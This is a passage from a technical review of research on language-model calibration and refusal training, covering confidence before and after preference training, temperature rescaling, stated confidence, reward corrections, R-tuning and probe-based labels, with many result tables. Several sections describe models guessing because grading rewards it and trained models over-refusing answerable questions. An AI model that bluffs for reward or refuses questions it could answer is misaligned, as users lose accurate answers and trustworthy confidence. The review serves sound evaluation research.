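The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). It plots the probability GPT-4 gave to each option against how often that option was right, using a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated", and post-training reduced its calibration significantly. Post-training combined human feedback with rewards based on written rules, so we can't attribute the whole change to people's preferences.

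Preference-trained models also differ widely in calibration. On questions from medical licensing exams, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that 93% of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right. For GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were right.

In more recent work, Nakkiran and colleagues compared a 7-billion-weight Mistral base model with a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They then checked whether this measure, which this report calls output consistency, matched accuracy. The first two models were better calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Every prompt contained five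 solved examples, so the difference remained even with in-context examples, which had brought davinci close to its tuned counterparts on SelfAware.

The same study included more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Base models, which have had no preference training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. But they became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, because the most common final answer was usually right even when many samples disagreed with it.

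In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights. They also ran the tuned versions without the usual chat format, to check whether the format caused any differences between the versions. The table gives averages over the six models on MMLU.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error of answer probabilities | Calibration error of stated percentages |
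|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.393 |
| Tuned, no chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.548 |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.608 |

Tuning accounts for most of the increase in calibration error, and the chat format adds a little. The extreme case is Gemma 3 4B, which was right on 58% of questions after tuning and had an error of 0.42, the same as if it had been completely certain of every answer. But "tuned" here covers everything the developers did after pretraining, so the Mistral comparison is better evidence about preference training.

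For the last column, the researchers asked each model how confident it was in each of the four options in turn. Only one option in four is right, so a model that gave every option 25% would have had an error of zero. A model would get an error of 0.608 by giving every option about 86%.

Preference training doesn't always raise calibration error. Leng and colleagues conclude that PPO made calibration worse, but in their own results for Llama3-8B, the error was lower after PPO in nine of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.437 to 0.257. But accuracy also rose, from 54.8% to 73.9%, and accuracy and error add up to almost 1 both before and after PPO. The model apparently stated nearly full confidence both times, and its error fell because it got more problems right. AUROC barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.52, so the stated confidence remained almost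 useless for spotting mistakes.

The effect of training also depends on how confident the model is beforehand. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), the model already had confidence close to 1 in most of its decisions. Reinforcement learning made its decisions more accurate but left its confidence almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved calibration.

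### Lost, hidden or unexpressed

Poorer calibration after training could mean that the model has lost information about which answers are right. The model could also have kept that information while its token probabilities (the probabilities it gives to possible next pieces of text) stopped reflecting it. Or training may have changed only how the model expresses confidence in words. Rescaling the probabilities or using a better prompt could fix the last two problems, but not the first.

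A general loss of factual knowledge is unlikely, since accuracy rose in all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied. OpenAI also reported large gains on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, after training GPT-4 on human feedback. The model may instead have lost information about its own accuracy, which we can test by rescaling its probabilities.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested a model trained on human feedback and found that its probabilities looked very badly calibrated. They then applied a temperature *T*, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. They used *T* = 2.5. If one option has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, this lowers the 97% to about 68%. Using this one temperature largely fixed calibration on three different tests.

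A temperature is a single number applied to every question, so it can't add information about which ones the model will get wrong. If it fixes calibration and the rescaled probabilities still range from low to high, that information must already have been in the original probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature could not repair.

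There is some evidence that human feedback makes a model worse at ranking its answers by confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that it generally worsened Llama-2-70B's token probabilities on both calibration error and a measure of selective accuracy, which is accuracy on the answers that remain after the least confident ones are removed. A simple change of scale would have left the order of the answers largely intact, so the worse selective accuracy suggests that the order got worse too.

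Later methods refine the rescaling. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token, the small unit of text a model writes at each step. They report improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence as the guide, so it needs no marked answers. This method reduced the calibration error of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. It also reduced GPT-4o's error from 21.2% to 7.0% using Gemma-3-12B, a far smaller model from another company. An unrelated model could supply the correction, so much of GPT-4o's error was probably due to general overconfidence.

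Rescaling can also hide a loss of information. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o gave its answer a probability of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. A fitted correction reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on MMLU to 4.8%. But every answer that starts at 1.0 gets the same corrected value, so no correction based on that number alone can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The model's hidden states might still contain information that distinguishes them. *BaseCal* (2026) uses hidden states to recover calibrated confidence from tuned models, which supports the view that at least some of the information survives training.

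### Confidence in words

A model can also state its confidence directly. Tian and colleagues asked five preference-trained models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, for an answer and a probability in the same reply. They compared that probability with how often the model gave its most common answer in ten samples. The stated probabilities were typically better calibrated than the sample frequencies, so the study is often taken as evidence in favor of human feedback.

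Across the five models and three sets of questions, stating a probability reduced calibration error in 12 of 15 comparisons but improved selective accuracy in only eight. For Claude 1, the sampled answers gave better selective accuracy in all three tests. This comparison slightly favors sampling, because taking the most common of ten answers may also improve accuracy. Still, better calibration did not reliably come with better discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

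The wording of the request had a large effect on calibration. On science questions, asking ChatGPT for four possible answers with probabilities, instead of one, cut its calibration error from 0.234 to 0.065. Its selective accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.763. Giving alternatives apparently made it less confident overall without making it much better at identifying doubtful answers.

Tian and colleagues did not ask base models to state their confidence, so their results can't show that human feedback created this ability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence both before and after tuning, and the stated percentages were worse calibrated after tuning in all six models. They then showed the tuned models identical answers, labelled either as the model's own reply or as the user's. The models stated 18 percentage points more confidence on average when the answer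 was labelled as their own. The difference was 27 points when the models chose from phrases such as "somewhat high", which the researchers converted to numbers.

The question and answer were the same in both cases, so this difference must come from how the model treats its own replies. The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's to improve calibration. That reduced calibration error for percentages by 0.179 on average, almost the same as the drop in confidence (0.181). The method seems to lower confidence generally, which helps because the models were already so overconfident.

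*Relying on the Unreliable* separates wording from token probabilities more directly. If models avoided hedges only because training had concentrated their probabilities, a higher sampling temperature should have brought the hedges back. Even at the maximum temperature, the models still used emphatic phrases more often than hedges. Raising the temperature therefore doesn't fix the choice of words, although it fixed the probabilities in Kadavath and colleagues' work.

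The newest evidence comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study in which six frontier models judged writers' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether a judgement was right or tended to be higher for wrong judgements. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so stated confidence depended mostly on which model gave it. The study covers one unusual task and has no base models for comparison, but it suggests that stated confidence can still be little more than a habit in current systems.

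### Correcting the reward

If reward models favour confident replies regardless of quality, developers can change the reward. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. In PPO-M, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better reply of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

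Here r̂ is the score of the reply with its confidence statement removed, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a reply scores one point above average, stating a confidence of 1 adds a point and stating 0 subtracts one. If it scores one point below average, the effects reverse.

These are the results for Llama3-8B on questions of common sense, answered without step-by-step reasoning.

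| | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

PPO-C removed about three quarters of the calibration error that remained after ordinary PPO, but the model's confidence scores were no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The corrections sometimes improved this separation, which AUROC measures. When Mistral-7B reasoned step by step about science questions, AUROC rose from 0.579 under ordinary PPO to 0.658 with PPO-M and 0.695 with PPO-C.

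PPO-C also doesn't reward honest probabilities. The adjustment is proportional to *s*, so a model earns the most reward by stating full confidence whenever its expected score is above average and none otherwise. The alternative points rule that Fang and colleagues tried in the prompt has the same flaw. The score also comes from the reward model, so it may not reflect whether the answer is true.

*LoVeC* (2025) applies DPO directly to stated confidence, using preference pairs based on GPT-4o's fact-checking. Llama-3-8B-Instruct remained severely overconfident after supervised fine-tuning on this task, but DPO reduced the overconfidence. DPO had increased overconfidence in the Mistral comparison and in *Know When You're Wrong*. The results presumably differ because LoVeC's preferences concern whether the stated confidence fits the facts, while the others concern the reply itself.

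### When guessing costs nothing

Rewards can encourage guessing even if the model knows exactly how likely it is to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam where a wrong answer and a blank both score zero. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance on each of the others. It can expect 64 points if it guesses on those 40 questions, but only 60 if it admits ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to favor methods that produce guessing.

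Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). This is Terven and colleagues' threshold rule with every score divided by 1 − *t*, so a model should again answer only if its probability of being right is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper mistakenly gives 2). In the example above, guessing on the 40 unknown questions would now lower the expected total to 60 + 4 − 36 × 3 = −44.

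The paper also explains why a well-calibrated base model still invents facts. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids such errors, but its output no longer matches its training text. Calibration in this sense therefore partly conflicts with a low rate of invented answers, and post-training has to give up some of one to improve the other.

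*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) accepts the argument about grading and recommends that tests also score calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) provides some experimental support. Its experiments trained models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights under different rewards. Rewarding only correctness left Qwen2.5-3B overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score left it well calibrated.

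One objection is that grading can't be the whole explanation, because Leng and colleagues found a bias towards confidence in reward models that learn from comparisons of replies, which involve no exam score. A more important limit is that the proposal, like Terven and colleagues' rule, doesn't help a model estimate its chance of being right. A model that guesses because guessing was rewarded may already give its answer a low chance. If new grading makes it stop, it will invent fewer answers without gaining any self-knowledge.

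### Rewarding "I don't know"

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used preference training to teach Llama-2-7b-chat to admit when it doesn't know an answer. They sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, argue that sorting training questions by whether the model answered correctly gives unreliable labels for questions near the edge of what the model knows.

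Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on half of the questions, with a refusal as the target for those it didn't know. They used the other half to build preference pairs, ranking a correct answer above a refusal for known questions and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. They applied DPO to these pairs and also trained a reward model on them, which they used either for PPO or to choose the best of ten replies.

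Their main score adds the share of questions the model answered correctly to the share it rightly declined. They measured it on new TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that the model had not trained on. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from the share of unknown questions in each set.

| | TriviaQA: right answers | TriviaQA: justified refusals | TriviaQA: total | Natural Questions: right answers | Natural Questions: justified refusals | Natural Questions: total |
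|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 19.8% | 41.7% | 61.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 15.9% | 54.0% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 20.9% | 45.6% | 66.5% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 23.1% | 42.1% | 65.2% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 20.6% | 47.4% | 68.0% |
| Declining everything | 0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

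On TriviaQA, all the trained models did much better than they would have by declining every question, so their refusals were clearly selective. On Natural Questions, declining every question would have beaten every method in the table. Preference training also seems to improve on supervised fine-tuning on TriviaQA, but it does worse on Natural Questions. On both datasets, the DPO model gave more right answers and made fewer justified refusals than the supervised one, as we would expect if DPO mainly lowered the confidence at which the model answers. Answering more often raises the score on TriviaQA, where the model can correctly answer 45% of the questions, but lowers it on Natural Questions, where it can correctly answer only 25%. Cheng and colleagues likewise say that preference training encouraged the model to answer more.

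Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a model needs to learn from its own gaps in knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, without preference training, to refuse questions that Mistral-7B or Baichuan2-7B got wrong instead of those it got wrong itself. Its total on TriviaQA fell from 74.8% to 69.0% with Mistral's labels and to 61.9% with Baichuan's. They concluded that a model needs training data based on its own knowledge.

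But the other models' labels also contained more refusals. Llama declined 65% of the questions after training on its own labels, 78% with Mistral's and 89% with Baichuan's. We can adjust for this by comparing how often Llama declined known and unknown questions. Much like the Refusal Index, this adjustment assumes that the model's tendency to refuse follows a bell curve in each group. The implied AUROC is about 0.80 with Llama's own labels, 0.79 with Mistral's and 0.75 with Baichuan's. Llama learned to recognise its own gaps almost as well from Mistral's mistakes as from its own, which suggests that it mostly learned which questions are hard for models in general.

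## Fine-tuning a model to decline questions it cannot answer

The simplest way to teach a model to decline questions it cannot answer is to fine-tune it on example questions, with "I don't know" as the target answer for those it gets wrong. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) did this with models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and researchers still use it as the standard baseline.

### The recipe

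Cheng and colleagues used a similar method in 2024. They sorted TriviaQA questions into known and unknown by sampling ten answers to each, as described in the previous section, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on both groups. The target was one of the model's own correct answers if the question was known, and otherwise a fixed refusal that began "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". A model can learn to produce such targets from its own hidden states or from cues in the question.

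The variant of R-tuning that replaces answers with refusals works in much the same way. The main version keeps the correct answer as the target and adds a statement of uncertainty, so the model still learns from every answer. *R-Tuning* reports that the refusal variant declined unanswerable questions at extremely high rates, while ordinary fine-tuned models seldom did. A model that declined every question would also have scored well on this test.

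Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model was somewhat selective, declining 84% of the unknown test questions but also 43% of the known ones. The strict labels may partly explain why it declined known questions, because a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown. When the researchers required fewer correct answers for a question to count as known, the model answered more questions.

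They also trained one model on the labels from every threshold at once, with a number in each prompt setting how cautious it should be. This lets developers change the refusal threshold without retraining. On Natural Questions, 72.3% of the model's replies were right answers or justified refusals. This was the best result of any method they tried, but still below the score a model would get by declining every question.

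Llama-2-70b-chat scored 80.6% on TriviaQA, against 74.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at recognising what they know. But a larger model also knows more answers, which can raise this score even if it is no better at telling which questions it can answer.

### Why the labels must fit the model

Fine-tuning a model on labels from another model can teach it to refuse questions it could answer, or to write facts it cannot recall because the target is an answer it doesn't know. In Cheng and colleagues' test of such labels, the main harm was that the model declined too often.

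*Stick to What You Know* provides stronger evidence that the training data should match the model. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Base and about 3,500 ordinary prompts with written answers, and split each answer into claims. To test whether the base model could recall a claim, they wrote five questions about it and sampled two replies to each. They counted the claim as known if replies to at least two questions supported it and replies to no more than two questions contradicted it.

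The researchers then built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The model knew all the factual claims in the first set's answers, half of those in the second and none of those in the third. The researchers asked the models trained on these sets for biographies of 500 people. The first model declined 214 times, the second 13 and the third 4. In the biographies the models did write, Wikipedia supported 52%, 40% and 39% of the claims, respectively.

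The three models were trained on the same number of refusals, so the difference must come from the answers. A likely explanation is that when the answers also contain facts unfamiliar to the model, its lack of knowledge no longer predicts which examples end in a refusal. The answers in the third set also contained fewer claims than those in the first, a difference the researchers could not fully control.

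Even labels that fit at first can become outdated, because they record what the model could do before training. An and colleagues tested an R-tuned model on questions with supporting documents. Their published scores imply that it correctly answered about one in six of the questions the original model had got wrong, so "I don't know" would no longer be the right label for those questions.

Later training can also undo the refusals. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-Chat-7B to recognise when a passage did not contain the answer to a question. Correct refusals rose from 58.3% to 84.4%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 79.3% to 52.4%. Further training on HotpotQA, a set of questions with definite answers, brought accuracy back up to 77.0% but cut correct refusals to 20.9%, below the original model's rate.

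The fine-tuned model could still recognise missing information. When Li and colleagues asked it to answer and then label the passage as sufficient or insufficient, it correctly labelled 66.7% of the insufficient passages, compared with 29.5% for the original model. It was also slightly better at labelling the sufficient ones. By this measure, it was better than the original at telling the two apart, even though it refused less often.

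### More careful labels

R-tuning treats every question as either known or unknown, but many fall somewhere in between. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) therefore gives each question a knowledge score *s*, the share of five sampled answers that are right. The question's weight in training is

w = (5s + 1) / 6.

A question the model always gets right has a weight of 1. One it never gets right has a weight of 1/6, and its target is the correct answer followed by a special marker that means "I don't know". Putting the marker after the answer worked better than putting it before the answer or replacing the answer with it. The researchers suggest that this lets the model judge its answer after writing most of it.

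They compared this method with R-tuning on Llama 3.2-3B, using the same marker for both. The table shows how often each model marked its right and wrong answers on general questions (HaluEval), medical exam questions (MedQA) and science questions (SciQ). The rates for wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracy and precision. The implied AUROC relies on the same bell-curve assumption used for Cheng and colleagues' results in the previous section.

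| | Right answers marked | Wrong answers marked | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, R-tuning | 50% | 90% | 0.81 |
| HaluEval, knowledge-weighted | 11% | 56% | 0.83 |
| MedQA, R-tuning | 75% | 90% | 0.66 |
| MedQA, knowledge-weighted | 22% | 51% | 0.72 |
| SciQ, R-tuning | 44% | 74% | 0.71 |
| SciQ, knowledge-weighted | 4% | 22% | 0.77 |

The knowledge-weighted model marked far fewer right answers as doubtful, but it also missed many more wrong ones, so most of the difference is a higher threshold for expressing doubt. Discrimination between right and wrong answers also seems to have improved, by 0.02 to 0.06. On HaluEval, the share of right answers marked as doubtful fell from 50% to 11%. More than half of that drop came from the new labels, since the share was 22% with the new labels and equal weights for all questions.

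An and colleagues instead took their labels from the model's hidden states. They trained a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probe defines a boundary between questions it classifies as known and unknown. The probe's AUROC fell below 0.6 near this boundary, so its labels there were little better than guesses. The researchers kept only the quarter of the remaining questions that lay farthest from the boundary and labelled each as known or unknown according to its side.

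The score is the harmonic mean of two F1s, one for answering and one for declining. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 after training with this method and 75.0 with R-tuning. Training on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary gave 73.2. A simpler filter, which kept questions only if ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong, gave 76.2. So nearly half of the gain over R-tuning didn't require reading the hidden states. The score also depends on how often the model declines, so a gain of two or three points isn't firm evidence that the model is better at telling which questions it can answer.

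### Errors that look like knowledge

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that one common kind of wrong answer looks the same as a right answer inside the model. If they are right, better labels can't help much.

If a model has no information about Brenda Johnston and must name the city where she was born, it might write "Portland". The researchers contrast this error, which isn't based on any strong association with her, with the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so the model has learned to associate the two. The same association can produce true statements. The paper's example, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong, but he did teach law there.

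In both the true and the false statement about Chicago, the model builds a detailed representation of Obama, carries it to the end of the prompt and uses it to choose a city. A probe can detect that the model is recalling something about him, but this doesn't reveal whether the result answers the question. The model has little to recall about Brenda Johnston, so its hidden states look different and it spreads its probability over many possible answers.

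To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about the parents, spouses and birth dates of people listed in Wikidata. They then blocked attention, which passes information between words, from the person's name to the later words. They classed an error as associated if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

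The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from LLaMA's correct answers.

| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last word's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

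Output consistency, measured with five samples per question, showed the same pattern. It was 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. Mistral's results were similar.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA to decline questions. They trained the first on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 questions paired with correct answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions the original model had answered correctly.

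The second copy learned from 1,000 associated errors and 1,000 correct answers. It declined only 33% of new questions that had produced associated errors and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated errors. The 33% would be evidence that this copy can tell associated errors from correct answers only if it declined clearly fewer of the questions that had produced correct answers.

The sorting method somewhat exaggerates the contrast. It classes an error as associated when the model relies on the name as strongly as it does for correct answers, so associated errors are by design harder to tell apart from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention but point out that the hidden states of the name and the last word show the same similarity. The best probe reached 0.69 on associated errors, so the model's hidden states do contain some information about them.

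The page-view result suggests that the first copy may have learned to decline questions about obscure people. The number of visits to a person's Wikipedia page identified unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe, although page views contain no information about the model. A model that avoided obscure people could therefore decline many of the right questions, which is useful, but an outside observer could use the same rule.

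Such a rule is weakest for famous subjects. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors for the least-viewed people and about 29% for the most-viewed. Training labels from a probe may have the same weakness, since the probe could classify a question that leads to an associated error as known. Both models are small by current standards, and the questions covered only four kinds of personal fact, so the proportions could be very different for larger models and other topics.

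### Declining too much

Over-refusal means declining questions that the model could have answered, as with the 29.5% in Cheang and colleagues' experiment. An and colleagues varied the mix of answers and refusals in a training set of 20,000 questions. When the set contained more refusals, the trained model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. They conclude that this kind of training cannot eliminate both wrong answers and over-refusal at once.

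*Stick to What You Know* reports precision and recall for a method called Recall Rewrite. The method edits each training answer to remove claims the base model can't recall, and replaces the answer with a refusal if too little remains. The test, UnknownBench, has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones have false premises, ask about invented concepts, or are real search questions with nouns replaced by invented ones. The table compares Qwen3-4B after ordinary fine-tuning and after Recall Rewrite. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

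| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answerable questions declined | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises, ordinary | 83.1% | 56.6% | 67.4% | 12% | 0.83 |
| False premises, Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 68.7% | 23% | 0.78 |
| Invented concepts, ordinary | 79.0% | 43.9% | 56.4% | 12% | 0.77 |
| Invented concepts, Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 68.8% | 27% | 0.77 |
| Altered searches, ordinary | 67.7% | 50.7% | 58.0% | 24% | 0.69 |
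| Altered searches, Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 69.9% | 47% | 0.73 |

F1 rose on all three sets, mostly because the model declined more often. A model that declined every question would have scored 66.7%. The fine-tuned model became slightly better at separating the altered searches, no better with invented concepts and worse with false premises.

The results for biographies are more favourable. After Recall Rewrite, the model declined 252 of the 500 requests, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. The refusals were selective, as almost all were for requests that had led the ordinary model to invent facts. The share of supported claims in the remaining biographies rose from 36% to 56%. But the total number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, and the researchers describe the result as "a more conservative response policy". The model also sometimes declined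 to describe well-known subjects.

### When the instruction disappears

As noted in the first section, a model in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* scored zero on unanswerable questions once the researchers removed the instruction to say "I don't know", even though half of its training prompts had lacked that instruction.

One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies the model already produces at least occasionally. For short questions, the study gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model almost never refused without the instruction, that half of the training data would have produced few refusals to reward.

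Whatever the reason, the model had learned to refuse when told that refusing was an option, but had not learned a general habit of checking what it knows. It may still have had the same information about which questions were unanswerable and failed to act on it, since removing the instruction left its weights unchanged. But a user who leaves out the instruction gets no benefit from that information, and the researchers recommend including such an instruction in the system prompt.

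Supervised training can avoid this weakness. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their model on questions alone, with no instruction to admit ignorance, and it still declined to answer 65% of new TriviaQA questions.

The study's main results also suggest that its models learned more than a phrase. On TriviaQA, training reduced Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from 65.9% to 18.8% and raised its right answers from 33.7% to 41.2%. Random refusals would have reduced right answers too, although the model had trained on TriviaQA questions and may have become better at answering them. On SimpleQA, which is much harder, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, mainly because the model declined almost every question, and right answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7%.

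### New subjects

If refusal training teaches a model to recognise its own ignorance, it should also help on questions unlike those in the training data. An and colleagues trained two models on TriviaQA and tested them on three other datasets. As a baseline, they prompted the original models to admit when they were unsure. The table shows their combined score for answering and declining, using the version of their method in which the probe reads the hidden state before the model answers.

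| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama3-8B, R-tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama3-8B, probe labels | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe labels | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

On TriviaQA, R-tuning was far better than the prompt. On the other sets its advantage mostly disappeared, apart from a large gain for Llama3-8B on SciQ, where the prompted model hardly ever declined the questions it got wrong. On Natural Questions, R-tuning made Llama3-8B much better at declining and much worse at answering, and the combined score stayed the same. Probe labels transferred somewhat better, but for Qwen3-8B they beat the prompt by only about two points on each new set.

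R-tuning looks better on tests that contain only unanswerable questions. R-tuned Llama3-8B declined 98.3% of questions about artificial entities and 98.1% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. A model that declined every question would score 100% on these tests, so the figures don't show whether the model is selective. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tested an R-tuned Llama 3.2-3B on SelfAware with answerable questions included. That model added its "I don't know" marker to 71% of its right answers, compared with 17% for the knowledge-weighted version.

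### Questions with retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt, so a model has to assess both its memory and those documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* tested Qwen-2.5-7B with and without irrelevant documents. The researchers first established which questions the model could answer from memory, then counted how often it declined those and how often it declined the rest. The rates below come from their published scores. The last method, in-context fine-tuning, is like R-tuning but includes irrelevant documents in the training prompts.

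| | Declined, could answer from memory | Declined, could not |
|---|---|---|
| No documents, original model | 0% | 5% |
| No documents, R-tuning | 11% | 28% |
| Ten irrelevant documents, original model | 36% | 37% |
| Ten irrelevant documents, R-tuning | 68% | 76% |
| Ten irrelevant documents, in-context fine-tuning | 27% | 58% |

Without documents, R-tuning taught the model to decline somewhat selectively. With ten irrelevant documents, the R-tuned model declined most questions, whether or not it could have answered them. R-tuning doubled the refusal rate in that setting but barely improved the model's ability to tell which questions it could answer. In-context fine-tuning did improve this ability, and the resulting model declined fewer of the questions it could answer, and more of those it couldn't, than the original model did.

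This improvement came with worse performance when useful documents were present. With one relevant document among the ten, the original model never declined and answered 86% of the questions correctly. The model with in-context fine-tuning declined 23%, and its correct answers and justified refusals together made up 79%. The models trained to refuse tended to decline questions they couldn't answer from memory, even when a document contained the answer.

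R-tuning does better when the documents contain the answer and the difficulty is in reading them. When An and colleagues tested this, the R-tuned model declined about 19% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly and 47% of those it had got wrong. With labels from a probe on the hidden state after the answer, the rates were about 23% and 65%, which suggests that the model distinguished the two groups better as well as declining more often. Labels from a probe on the hidden state before the answer led to a slightly lower score than R-tuning.

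## Training a model to state its probability of being right

When a model states its probability of being right, rather than only answering or declining, the user can decide how much doubt to accept. This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower probabilities. Researchers have trained models to state such probabilities by fine-tuning them on answers marked right or wrong and, more recently, by rewarding honest probabilities.

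### Judging an answer and predicting success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced two probabilities that later work still uses. P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. To measure it, the model answers a question, sees its answer again with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and gives a probability to "(A) True". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability, estimated before the model writes anything, that it will answer a question correctly.

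P(True) needs no training. Kadavath and colleagues tested it on models with up to 52 billion weights. Without solved examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, and Fang and colleagues later found much the same with records of past performance. P(True) also improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt listed five of the model's answers to the same question before asking about one of them. This may have helped because the list shows the model how consistent its answers are.

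P(IK) does need training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, added an extra output to the model, and fine-tuned it to predict how many of the answers would be right. They tested it on four other tasks: arithmetic, guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), writing Python functions, and school mathematics (GSM8K). They also trained a second version on all of these except GSM8K.

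| | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
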